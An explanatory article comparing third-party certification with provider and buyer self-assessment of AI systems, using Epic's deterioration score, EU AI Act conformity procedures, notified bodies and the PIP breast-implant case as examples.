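# Third-party certification and buyer self-assessment of AI systems

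## What is being judged, and by whom

Organisations that buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems need a way to check that a system does what they require. In third-party certification, an independent body examines the system and attests that it meets stated requirements, and every buyer can rely on the result. In buyer self-assessment, each buyer judges the system for itself, usually with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with scoring levels and pass marks. The provider, which is the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, can also check its own product and declare that it conforms.

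A hospital choosing an early-warning score may meet all of these. An early-warning score is software that reads the records of patients on ordinary wards and alerts staff when someone is likely to need intensive care or to die. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software has about 41% of the inpatient market, offers one called the Epic Deterioration Index. Epic trains its predictive models on data from a small number of hospitals, and customers can use them as supplied or adapt them to local data first. The hospital has to decide whether to trust the index with its own patients.

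Researchers often rate a predictive model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In Epic's documentation, the results from three sites average 0.80. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled seven outside studies of the index and got 0.79, so on average the outside results nearly matched Epic's.

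The average is a poor guide to any one hospital. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), the largest of those seven studies, compared six scores on 362,926 admissions at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System. The Epic index reached 0.86 at one campus and 0.73 at another. Its overall result was 0.808, slightly below the 0.829 of NEWS, a free score from the Royal College of Physicians that staff can calculate by hand.

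### First, second and third party

The usual vocabulary for such judgements comes from the international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020). It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". For the hospital, this means that nobody can assess the index's conformity until someone writes down how many deteriorations it must catch and how many false alarms the wards can bear. The definition that appears with *Annex VI* of the EU's 2024 AI Act is narrower. It covers only the requirements that the Act sets for high-risk systems, not anything else a buyer might want.

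ISO/IEC sorts assessments by the interest of whoever carries them out. When Epic tests its own index, the assessment is first-party, even if Epic pays a consultant to run the tests under its control. When the hospital or a consultant working for it tests the index, the assessment is second-party, because the hospital has a "user interest" in the product. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

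A first-party statement of conformity is called a declaration, and in the EU it accompanies the CE marking on the product. A third-party statement is called a certification, and a separate body can vouch for the certifier's competence through accreditation. There is no term for a second-party statement. A hospital that has assessed the index and is satisfied with it switches it on, and does not have to explain its decision to other hospitals.

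The standard's examples of second parties include regulators that enforce consumer-protection law, because they represent users. By that reading, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears some AI medical devices for sale, is closer to a hospital that buys them than to a commercial certifier. In practice, though, the FDA resembles a certifier in the way that matters most to buyers, because it judges a product once for all of them.

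Independence also does not guarantee impartiality. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. In the Yale comparison, a score called eCART performed clearly best, at 0.895, and the authors' affiliations include AgileMD, the company that obtained FDA clearance for eCART. The study is therefore partly first-party evidence about eCART. Its evidence about the Epic index comes from both a user, Yale New Haven, and a competitor. Its ranking of the Epic index below NEWS also needs some caution, because Edelson and colleagues cite two earlier academic studies in which the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS.

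### Two meanings of "self-assessment"

People use "self-assessment" for both first-party and second-party judgements, which causes a lot of confusion. Under the EU AI Act, a provider following the procedure in Annex VI checks its own high-risk system by "internal control", and guides to the law commonly call this self-assessment. In Australia, Digital NSW, the digital office of the New South Wales government, describes its AI Assessment Framework as a "self-assessment framework". Staff at government agencies fill in that form, and their agency may be buying the system from someone else. OpenGov Asia, a news site on government technology, reported that the framework was mandatory for agencies and applied both to AI they procured and to AI they built.

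Both uses make sense once it is clear what is being assessed. An agency reviewing its own plan to use a product is assessing itself, but when it judges the product it has bought, it is a second party assessing someone else's work. The terms "provider self-declaration" and "buyer self-assessment" distinguish the cases.

These assessments should be kept apart because the assessors have different knowledge and incentives. A provider knows how it built the system and profits when the system passes, while a buyer knows much less about the system and has to live with a wrong verdict. Buyers can also be tempted to pass a system. The New South Wales framework was meant partly for project and executive sponsors, who have a reason to want their project to go ahead. The state has since changed the framework. According to the iTnews article *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, the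 responsible office said the new version replaces "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a more rigid process, which could cut the work from days to under half an hour.

### The model, the system in use and the provider's management

An assessor also has to decide what to examine. A model is the trained program that turns patient data into a number. The system as deployed at a site includes the model, the data fed into it, the alert threshold, and the staff who respond to alerts.

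The hospital chooses the alert threshold, and that choice alone can turn one model into two very different systems. Edelson and colleagues calculated that with a threshold of 41, the Epic index would have raised an alert during a third of all admissions and caught 82% of the patients who deteriorated, with a median warning time of 31 hours. With a threshold of 54, it would have raised an alert during about a tenth of admissions and caught 54% of those patients, with a median warning time of one hour.

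The patients also affect how well a model performs. Patel and colleagues list two studies of another Epic product, an end-of-life index, that used the same threshold of 45. The index identified 63% of those who died among people with metastatic cancer, but 23% among adults aged 65 and over in the general population. Results can also depend on how staff respond. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, describes a five-hospital study of TREWS, an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower where clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly, so some of that difference may have other causes. A test of the model on stored records would not measure the effect of staff response.

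An assessment can also judge the provider's management processes, such as how the company controls its training data, tests a release before shipping it and handles complaints. Certifiers treat this as separate work. In their technical report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC match each activity to its own standard: ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifying management systems, ISO/IEC 17065 for certifying products, processes and services, and ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratory testing. They prefer ISO/IEC 17065 for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act.

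A certificate for one of these objects therefore provides little evidence about the others. A company can follow its quality procedures fully and still sell a score that ranks patients badly at a particular hospital. Similarly, a model that ranks patients well in a laboratory can give nurses too many false alarms because somebody set the threshold too low. A buyer should first read the certificate's scope, which gives the range of objects or characteristics it covers.

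### Why buyers need help

The provider holds much of the information a hospital would like to have. Cummings, Ansari and colleagues compared the Epic index with their own model in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (2021) and observed that Epic had not publicly shared details of the index's structure, parameters or training. Three years later, according to Edelson and colleagues, Epic's development and validation study for the index was still unpublished.

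Two of Epic's other products performed worse in outside studies than Epic had reported. For its sepsis model, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the outside studies that Patel and colleagues pooled gave 0.65, with individual hospitals as low as 0.54, barely better than chance. For the end-of-life index, Epic reported 0.89 and the pooled figure was 0.76. A hospital could not have told from Epic's documentation that the deterioration figure would hold up elsewhere and the sepsis figure would not. Epic need not have misreported anything. Patel and colleagues suggest that the models may have fitted their development data too closely, been used on different patients, or become less accurate as medical practice changed.

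In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe what can happen to a market when buyers cannot judge quality. The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose half the early-warning scores on sale are good and worth $100,000 a year to a hospital, and half are poor and worth $20,000. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $60,000. If a good score costs $70,000 a year to build and support, its provider loses money at that price and leaves the market. Hospitals then learn that only poor scores remain, and the price drops to $20,000. Hospitals would have paid more than the good score cost if they could have recognised it. A trustworthy certificate would let them do so, as would a good enough test of their own.

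AI purchases only partly fit this story. A hospital can run a score silently for some months and compare its predictions with what happens to patients before any nurse acts on an alert. Patel and colleagues recommend this as a minimum. The seller also lacks information, since Epic cannot know how its index will perform on wards whose data it has never seen. An outside certifier with full access to the model would not know this at first either.

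### How often rules call for an outsider

Governments could address the information problem by requiring independent checks, but so far many have not. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. Its sample includes the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil, but not the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The study found 136 provisions that direct someone to evaluate an AI model or system, or to verify claims about one. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow an independent third party to do the work. The two sets overlap because some instruments offer a choice.

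In this count, "self-assessment" includes both a developer testing its own model and an agency reviewing its own use of a purchased one, because the researchers coded whether the evaluator was independent of the party under evaluation. Forty-three of the 136 provisions place the duty on deployers, the EU's term for organisations that use an AI system in their own work, and forty place it on providers. The count of ninety is good evidence that rules seldom require an outside evaluator, but it doesn't measure how often they rely on provider self-declaration in particular.

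The count also reflects the amount of text more than its legal force, because the researchers made one record for each section of a document and only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Most provisions name a kind of test but not the threshold, the benchmark or what would count as failure. Under ISO/IEC's definition, an internal or external assessor therefore has very little to demonstrate.

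### Three tests for comparing the methods

Any assessment should be hard to game, so that a system is unlikely to pass without meeting the requirement. Such a false pass can happen even when nobody lies. For example, a provider could test its model at ten hospitals and publish accurate results from only the best five. False passes are less likely when the people who gain from a pass do not choose the test cases or the assessor, and when someone later compares the verdict with the system's results in use and can act on a mismatch.

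An assessment method also has to deal with change. Providers update their models, and hospitals alter thresholds, patient mix and routines even when the model stays the same. ISO/IEC uses the term "surveillance" for repeating an assessment so that its statement remains valid. A method handles change well if each verdict identifies the version and settings it covers, a significant alteration prompts a new check, and the new result arrives before buyers have relied on the old one for long. Rechecking everything after every small update would satisfy the last condition but might cost more than the system is worth.

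The remaining test is buyer capacity, or how much the method requires of the buyer. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends adapting the second version of its sepsis model on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency-department encounters. The smallest Yale campus in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues contributed 10,130 ward admissions in more than four and a half years. Counting emergency visits that ended without admission would narrow that gap, but a small hospital may still have too little data, and it would also need someone to analyse it. A method does well on this test if a hospital with no data scientists can reach much the same decision as a well-staffed one would in its place, at a price it can afford. Certification has an advantage here because one assessor does the work for every buyer, but only on questions whose answer is the same at every hospital.

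## How a provider declares its own AI system conforming in the EU

The EU AI Act makes provider self-declaration the normal procedure for many "high-risk" systems. High-risk is a legal category for uses of AI that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and only systems in that category need a conformity assessment before sale.

A hospital's early-warning score would usually fall outside this group because it would normally count as a medical device in the EU, and device law requires an outside assessor for most such software. But if the same hospital bought a program to rank applicants for nursing jobs, it would be relying on the provider's own assessment.

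### Which systems take this route

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. Point 1 is biometrics, which includes software that recognises faces or emotions. Points 2 to 8 cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers of systems in points 2 to 8 to use a procedure based on "internal control", which does not involve a notified body (a certifier that a member state has designated). A provider of hiring software can still pay an outside firm to examine it, but the provider must carry out the legal procedure itself and take responsibility for it.

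Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied the EU's technical standards or, where these exist, the Commission's specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the law for that product.

The provider also makes the first decision about whether its system is high-risk. A system used in an Annex III area can be exempt if it poses no significant risk. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples systems that perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already completed. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt, so most programs that rank job applicants should remain high-risk.

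A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, must still register the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, shortened the registration entry for these providers. National authorities can ask to see the full assessment.

### From quality system to CE marking

Annex VI of the EU AI Act sets out three checks. The provider first checks its quality management system, the written procedures for designing, testing, releasing and monitoring its products. A guide from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, divides quality management into areas such as change management, design verification and quality assurance. For example, a company that sells hiring software would need to decide who approves a new version and what happens when a customer reports that the program is rejecting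 qualified people.

Small companies can do some of this in a simpler form, an option the 2026 regulation extended from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies. The regulation also provides for a simplified documentation form, which somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies may use too. Two providers who sign the same declaration may therefore have done rather different amounts of paperwork.

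The provider next examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists seven requirements, which might apply to hiring software as follows.

| Requirement | What the provider of a hiring tool might have to show |
|---|---|
| Risk management | How the ranking could harm applicants, and what the provider has done about it |
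| Data governance | Where the training data came from, and whether they suit the jobs and applicants in question |
| Technical documentation | A file describing the system's design, training and testing |
| Record-keeping | Automatic logs of the system's operation |
| Transparency | Instructions that let an employer interpret a score |
| Human oversight | A way for a recruiter to question, override or stop the system |
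| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test results, including how the system copes with unusual or malicious input |

Few of these requirements set a numerical threshold. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, and the provider must work out what is appropriate for ranking nurses. In ISO/IEC's terms, the provider writes much of the specified requirement and then demonstrates that its product fulfils it.

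In the last check, the provider verifies that its design and development process, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation. The provider should have tested the system during development, and at the assessment it reviews the records. Annex VI does not prescribe a separate round of testing at this point.

A provider that is satisfied that its system conforms signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes sole responsibility for that conclusion. It keeps the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. It also applies the CE marking, which can be digital for software.

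The European Commission's *Article 49* also requires the provider to register itself and its system in an EU database before the sale, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* requires it to keep the information up to date. Most of the database is open to the public, but systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Critical-infrastructure systems go into national registers. Public authorities must also register their own use of most Annex III systems, so someone applying for a job at a public hospital could in principle look up whether it uses software to rank applicants.

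### What the mark tells a buyer

When a hiring tool carries the CE marking under the AI Act, the buyer knows that an identifiable company has accepted legal responsibility for it and that there should be a technical file that authorities can demand. The buyer also receives instructions for use, which must include the system's accuracy. But the buyer has no general right to the technical file, so it usually cannot check how the provider arrived at the accuracy figures.

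If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the CE mark. A mark without a number means that the provider assessed the system alone. *Article 48* states that where other EU legislation also requires CE marking for a product, the mark indicates that the system fulfils that law too. A video-interview booth could therefore carry the mark today because of its electrical safety, with no assessment of the software that scores the interviews. A careful buyer would ask for the declaration, which names the laws it covers.

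Jacobs and colleagues warn that a completed assessment will often not justify concluding that a system meets all mandatory safety requirements. They also point out that the CE mark does not protect a provider from product liability claims.

Even an honest and competent declaration does not establish how the system will perform at a particular site. A hospital that recruits many nurses trained abroad would still need to check whether the system's ranking works for those applicants.

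### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's broad requirements into procedures a company can follow. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write these standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. A standard gains legal effect once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

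From then on, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). An authority that doubts the system would have to show where it falls short. Providers can use other methods but must justify them, and Berendt and colleagues expect the extra cost and uncertainty to push most companies towards the standards.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) reported in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that the set of standards was still incomplete after missing its original 2025 target. Some companies already hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, but these cover the company's management and do not show that any particular system complies.

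A provider of biometric software can use internal control only if standards exist or the Commission has issued specifications in their place. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. A provider of hiring or credit software must use internal control whether or not standards exist. If standards are still missing when the rules take effect, it can declare conformity based on its own reading of the seven requirements, with no outside check before sale.

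### When the rules apply

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them, mainly citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The classification of high-risk systems, the requirements and the providers' duties now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

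No provider has to declare that its hiring tool conforms until December 2027, so until then a buyer can't conclude anything from a missing mark. Many tools will lack one for some time afterwards, because systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the regulation's introductory text, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit can keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

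In 2029, a private hospital could therefore be choosing between two lawful hiring tools, one with the mark and one without. The unmarked tool, which is older, might be just as good. To understand why it has no mark, the hospital would have to ask when the provider first sold it and what has changed since. Providers often update AI software, so many of these exemptions may end early, depending on which updates count as significant.

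### The argument over self-assessment

The EU legislature explained this route in *Recital 125* of the Act's introductory text, published by the European Commission. It limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers at the time had experience in product safety, and the risks in Annex III are of a different nature. For example, a firm that knows how to test a pressure vessel may not know how to detect discrimination in a ranking of job applicants. The legislature still considered third-party assessment important for high-risk AI because these systems are complex and risky.

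Article 43 also allows the Commission to require the notified-body procedure instead of internal control for systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

The argument from inexperience was reasonable when the Act was written, but the Act does little to give certifiers the experience they lack. The 2026 regulation added a list of the categories for which member states can designate notified bodies. The list covers AI in regulated products, three kinds of biometric system, and general types of technology such as text processing or generative AI. It has no category for hiring, education or credit. Certifiers may learn about such systems through voluntary work, but they will not do so through the Act's own procedure. Providers know their own products, but they also lack experience of proving that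 a system respects fundamental rights.

Berendt and colleagues take the opposite view in a position paper for the Weizenbaum Institute, a German institute that studies digital society. They argue that self-certification contradicts basic principles of independent oversight, especially in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, where a bad decision can do lasting damage. Their first recommendation is mandatory audits by independent third parties, and they also want audits repeated over a system's life. Two of the paper's nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing and certification company, and such firms would gain business from mandatory audits. The other authors come mainly from universities and research institutes.

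Their other main complaint is about how the standards are made. Large companies can afford to send experts to the drafting committees, they say, while civil society groups often have only observer status, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto the result. This is a serious objection to the whole system, but it is not a reason to prefer certification to self-declaration, because a notified body would normally assess a system against the same standards. If a standard allowed too large a gap in accuracy between men and women, an independent certifier could pass the system as easily as its provider could.

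### A trial run with emotion recognition

No provider has yet had to sign a declaration for an Annex III system, so nobody can count how many such declarations are wrong. Autischer and colleagues provide limited early evidence from their assessment of the software behind RIOT, an art installation whose film changes course according to the emotions a camera detects in the viewer's face. An earlier attempt had stalled because the original software's developers no longer maintained it, so the researchers rebuilt the model and tried to make it pass.

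The researchers used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It covers six dimensions of trustworthy AI, and they examined two of them, reliability and fairness. They left out others that also carried medium risk because they ran out of time.

The rebuilt model classified faces as angry, fearful, calm or surprised and was right about 54% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. That accuracy was poor but usable on paper, but testing showed that the model rated all four emotions as almost equally likely on nearly every face. It gave its chosen answer an average probability of only about 27%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible answers, was 1.38, and the maximum for four answers is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.386. The existing documentation had reported the accuracy but not how evenly the probabilities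 were spread.

That matters for Annex VI, under which the provider examines documents. If a provider never measured a weakness, its own file won't show it. Unlike a certifier or a buyer, though, the provider can examine the system's internals and repair it. The researchers enlarged the model from about 1,700 adjustable parameters to more than 300,000, added a third set of images, and labelled every face by apparent gender, race and age to compare groups.

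Accuracy rose to 68%, above the assessment's 60% minimum, and average confidence rose to 78.7%. The gain in accuracy is only approximate, because the earlier and later accuracy figures come from different sets of images. If 78.7% is an average over all the test images, the new model is overconfident, because it is right about ten percentage points less often than its probabilities imply. The assessment counted the increase in confidence as an improvement.

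The fairness results show even more clearly how much a self-assessor gets to decide:

| Group | Accuracy of the improved model |
|---|---|
| Women | 69.8% |
| Men | 66.2% |
| Caucasian | nearly 70% |
| Asian | 67% |
| African-American | 62% |
| Under 70 | above 68% |
| 70 and over | 45.6% |

The researchers judged the gaps acceptable and concluded that the system met the catalogue's fairness criteria, even though accuracy for the oldest group was more than 20 points lower than for everyone else. They disclosed this problem and explained that they had found no more training images of people over 70 and that older people were not the installation's main audience. They added that the problem would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other uses. This was sensible for an art installation, but the same people chose the groups, set the acceptable gap and decided when to make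 an exception. A company with a product to launch would have the same freedom and a stronger motive to use it.

The result also falls well short of legal conformity, as Autischer and colleagues acknowledge. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so passing it creates no presumption of conformity. The exercise left out much of what the Act requires, including the quality management system and the formal assessment that ends in a declaration. The provider could not have used internal control for this system anyway. Emotion recognition is a biometric use, and with no harmonised standards or common specifications to apply, the provider would have needed a notified body.

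### Inspection after sale

Internal control involves no outside check before sale, so it relies on the provider to monitor its own product afterwards and report serious incidents. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, note that Annex VI calls for only a one-time assessment of the quality management system. A notified body would keep that system under surveillance.

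Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that inspect products already on sale, provide the outside check. National authorities will supervise most hiring tools. The European Commission's AI Office supervises many of the systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can enter business premises, examine data and order a company to give access to its system and explain it. It can also act on complaints, including those from dissatisfied buyers.

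These powers deter careless declarations only if companies expect someone to use them. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for smaller companies the limit is the lower of the two. A small company with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €300,000. If repairing a biased ranking tool cost €60,000, a company that expected the maximum fine and cared only about the fine would repair the tool if it put its chance of being caught above one in five. Lawsuits, lost customers and the risk of having to withdraw the product would make it more likely to repair the tool, and expecting a smaller fine would make it less likely.

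The chance of inspection is hard to estimate. In July 2026 the European Union still described delays in setting up national authorities as a threat to the rules taking effect properly. Under the regulation, the AI Office should have adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the amount is left to the EU's budget procedure. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system supervised by the AI Office can ask the office to step in. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and buyers may meanwhile keep using the system, relying on the provider's declaration.

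## How a notified body assesses an AI system

Suppose a hospital wants camera software that recognises patients with dementia who have wandered off their ward. The software compares faces in the corridors with a database of patients, a process the EU AI Act calls remote biometric identification. The provider must have a notified body assess the software unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications.

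A provider that has fully applied the standards can still choose a notified body. Once the standards are complete, however, many providers of biometric software will be able to avoid outside assessment. For systems intended for use by police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure. The notified body audits the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system. A provider using internal control reviews the same two things itself, but a notified body can demand more evidence, refuse a certificate and audit the provider again later.

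### The application and the quality audit

The provider applies to a notified body of its choice. It submits documentation of its quality system, a list of the AI systems that the quality system covers, and the technical file for each. It must also declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, which stops it from applying to several and using whichever approves it.

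The notified body decides whether the quality system meets the Act's requirements and gives its reasons. At the company selling the camera software, an auditor might ask where the faces in the training data came from, who can approve a release, and what happens when a hospital reports that the software keeps confusing two patients. If the company later wants to change its quality system or add a product to the list, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether the approval still holds.

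### From the documents to the model

The notified body then examines the technical file. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary through a remote connection. For example, the provider might report in the file that the software recognises 97% of patients. The assessor might look through the test images and find that few of the people are over 80 and nearly all face the camera. The assessor could then ask the provider for a further test on more suitable images. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

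The notified body can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking conformity, and it must give reasons for its request. For face recognition, this restriction may do little harm, because an assessor who can run the software on new photographs can measure its errors without seeing its parameters. The restriction would be a bigger obstacle to finding a fault that appears only in rare conditions nobody thought to test.

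These powers help only if the notified body uses them. Autischer and colleagues tested an emotion-recognition model and found that its probabilities were nearly uniform. A notified body could have found this in an afternoon by running the model, but would have missed it if it had only read the file.

Annex VII uses phrases such as "where relevant" and "as appropriate", which leave the depth of the review largely to the assessor, so two notified bodies could examine the same product quite differently. A forthcoming European standard, prEN 18285, should reduce this difference. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, it sets out the phases of an assessment, the types of evidence needed for each requirement, and the roles of the provider and the assessor.

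### The certificate and later audits

If the system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and gives the conclusions of the examination and any conditions. Under Article 44 of the Act, a certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years before it needs renewal. The provider still signs the declaration of conformity and remains responsible for the system.

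A notified body that refuses a certificate must explain why in detail. If the problem is the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before it can apply again. For example, a company that trained its face recognition system on too few older people could not solve the problem by adding a warning to the instructions.

After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits to check that the provider still follows its approved quality system. Annex VII does not specify how often these audits must take place. The provider must give the notified body access to the premises where it designs, develops and tests its AI systems, and the notified body may run extra tests on certified systems. The provider must also report any planned change that could affect conformity. The notified body then decides whether to reassess the system or add a supplement to the certificate.

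### AI inside regulated products

The hospital's early-warning score would follow a different procedure. Medical devices, toys, lifts and many other products have their own EU laws, and the AI Act uses the procedures in those laws so that manufacturers do not need two separate assessments. One notified body can assess the score as a medical device and check it against the AI Act's requirements at the same time.

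Jacobs and colleagues tabulated the procedures that this arrangement brings in, marking which ones each category of product may use. Most of the product laws draw on a common set of EU procedures called modules, which are lettered A to H and have several variants. Annex VII largely mirrors Module H1, but among the product laws in the table, only those on lifts and cableways offer that module. Many other products can use procedures that look quite different.

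| Procedure | What the notified body does | Does it audit the quality system? |
|---|---|---|
| Modules B and C | Examines the design, then leaves the manufacturer to control production | No |
| Modules B and F | Examines the design, then checks products against it | No |
| Module G | Examines an individual unit | No |
| Module H1 | Audits the quality system and examines the design | Yes |
| Annex VII of the AI Act | Audits the quality system and examines the technical file | Yes |

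A route without a quality audit may be adequate for a boiler valve, since an inspector can test one valve and expect the next off the production line to behave the same way. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single examination is inconclusive for AI systems that keep learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict. An assessor also needs to know how the company notices and handles unexpected behaviour, and only repeated checks can show whether the company follows its own procedures. Medical device law has its own assessment procedures instead of the modules, and one of them closely resembles Annex VII, so the provider of an early-warning score may already face a quality audit.

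The original Article 43(3) of the AI Act gave notified bodies the Annex VII powers over data, tests and models in these product assessments, but did not add the quality audit. The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act would add the audit and delete the powers. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would close one gap and open another, because a product law that relied only on quality assurance would no longer require anyone to test the AI itself. BSI (2026), a British standards and certification group, also asked lawmakers to restore the powers so that notified bodies could assess the datasets.

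Under the final version, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a notified body assessing AI in a regulated product must now audit the quality system and keep it under surveillance, and it also has access to the data and, as a last resort, the model. This answers the main criticism Jacobs and colleagues made of the borrowed procedures.

### When AI does not require an outside assessor

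Under the amended article, a manufacturer also does not need a notified body just because its product contains a high-risk AI system as a safety component. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep this option only if they also follow harmonised standards, or the Commission's specifications where applicable, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

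A toy robot might use AI to stop its motor when a child's finger gets caught. Once suitable standards exist for both the toy and the AI, its manufacturer could assess the robot without a notified body by following both sets, but would still need one if it followed only the toy standards. The early-warning score's manufacturer doesn't have this option, because following standards doesn't remove the need for a notified body in the classes where device law requires one.

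Machinery no longer follows this arrangement. The 2026 regulation moved it to a different list, and the Commission must write requirements for high-risk AI into machinery law itself, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Risks that the product classes miss

Jacobs and colleagues also criticize the rule that AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product law already requires third-party assessment, and this criticism still stands. Legislators wrote most of those laws without AI in mind and classified products by other dangers, such as how far a medical device enters the body or how large a boat is. If adding AI makes a product more dangerous but leaves it in the same class, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems may not apply.

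Machinery law deals with part of this problem by requiring outside assessment of safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. Medical device law has similar rules, but most of the other product laws do not.

Custom-made medical devices are the clearest gap. A manufacturer might write software that recommends a treatment for one particular patient, and a wrong recommendation could kill. Device law puts such software in its highest risk class, but because it is custom-made and not implanted, the manufacturer does not need a notified body. The AI in it therefore does not count as high-risk, and the requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy do not apply. Jacobs and colleagues think lawmakers probably did not intend this and call for an urgent correction. The exemption would not cover an ordinary early-warning score, which a company sells for use on many patients.

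Borrowing the classes is defensible because manufacturers already know them and because they keep harmless products out of an expensive procedure. But the legislature could have kept those advantages and still added a rule for products that AI makes more dangerous.

### Who may carry out the assessments

Certifiers that already work under product law can assess AI against the AI Act's requirements if their existing notification covered certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. To reduce duplication, the 2026 regulation lets them submit a single application under both laws where the product law allows it.

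Existing certifiers may lose their power to assess AI systems about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect. The regulation's introductory text describes that power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article itself sets only a deadline for applying for designation. If authorities follow the introductory text, a certifier still waiting for its designation could not complete assessments in the last months before the rules apply, when demand would probably be highest.

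Under Article 75(1e), the European Commission's AI Office is responsible for assessing high-risk systems under its supervision that need third-party assessment before sale. Its supervision of systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model excludes AI in regulated products, so its assessments of these systems will mainly concern biometrics, such as emotion-recognition software that a large AI company builds on its own model.

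Under the regulation, the Commission "shall entrust" these assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and can lose the task immediately if they do it badly. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly. The provider therefore appears to lose the choice of certifier that an ordinary Annex VII applicant has.

### What happened with breast implants

No notified body has a record of assessing systems under the AI Act, but notified bodies have assessed medical devices since the 1990s. Their best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants.

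The German certifier TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body and had approved its quality system. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the facts in its 2017 judgment *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. During those years it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. French inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, after unusually many reports of ruptured implants.

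Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using the approved silicone. The court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. But they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations when there was evidence that a device might not conform. The court left the conditions for compensating patients largely to national law.

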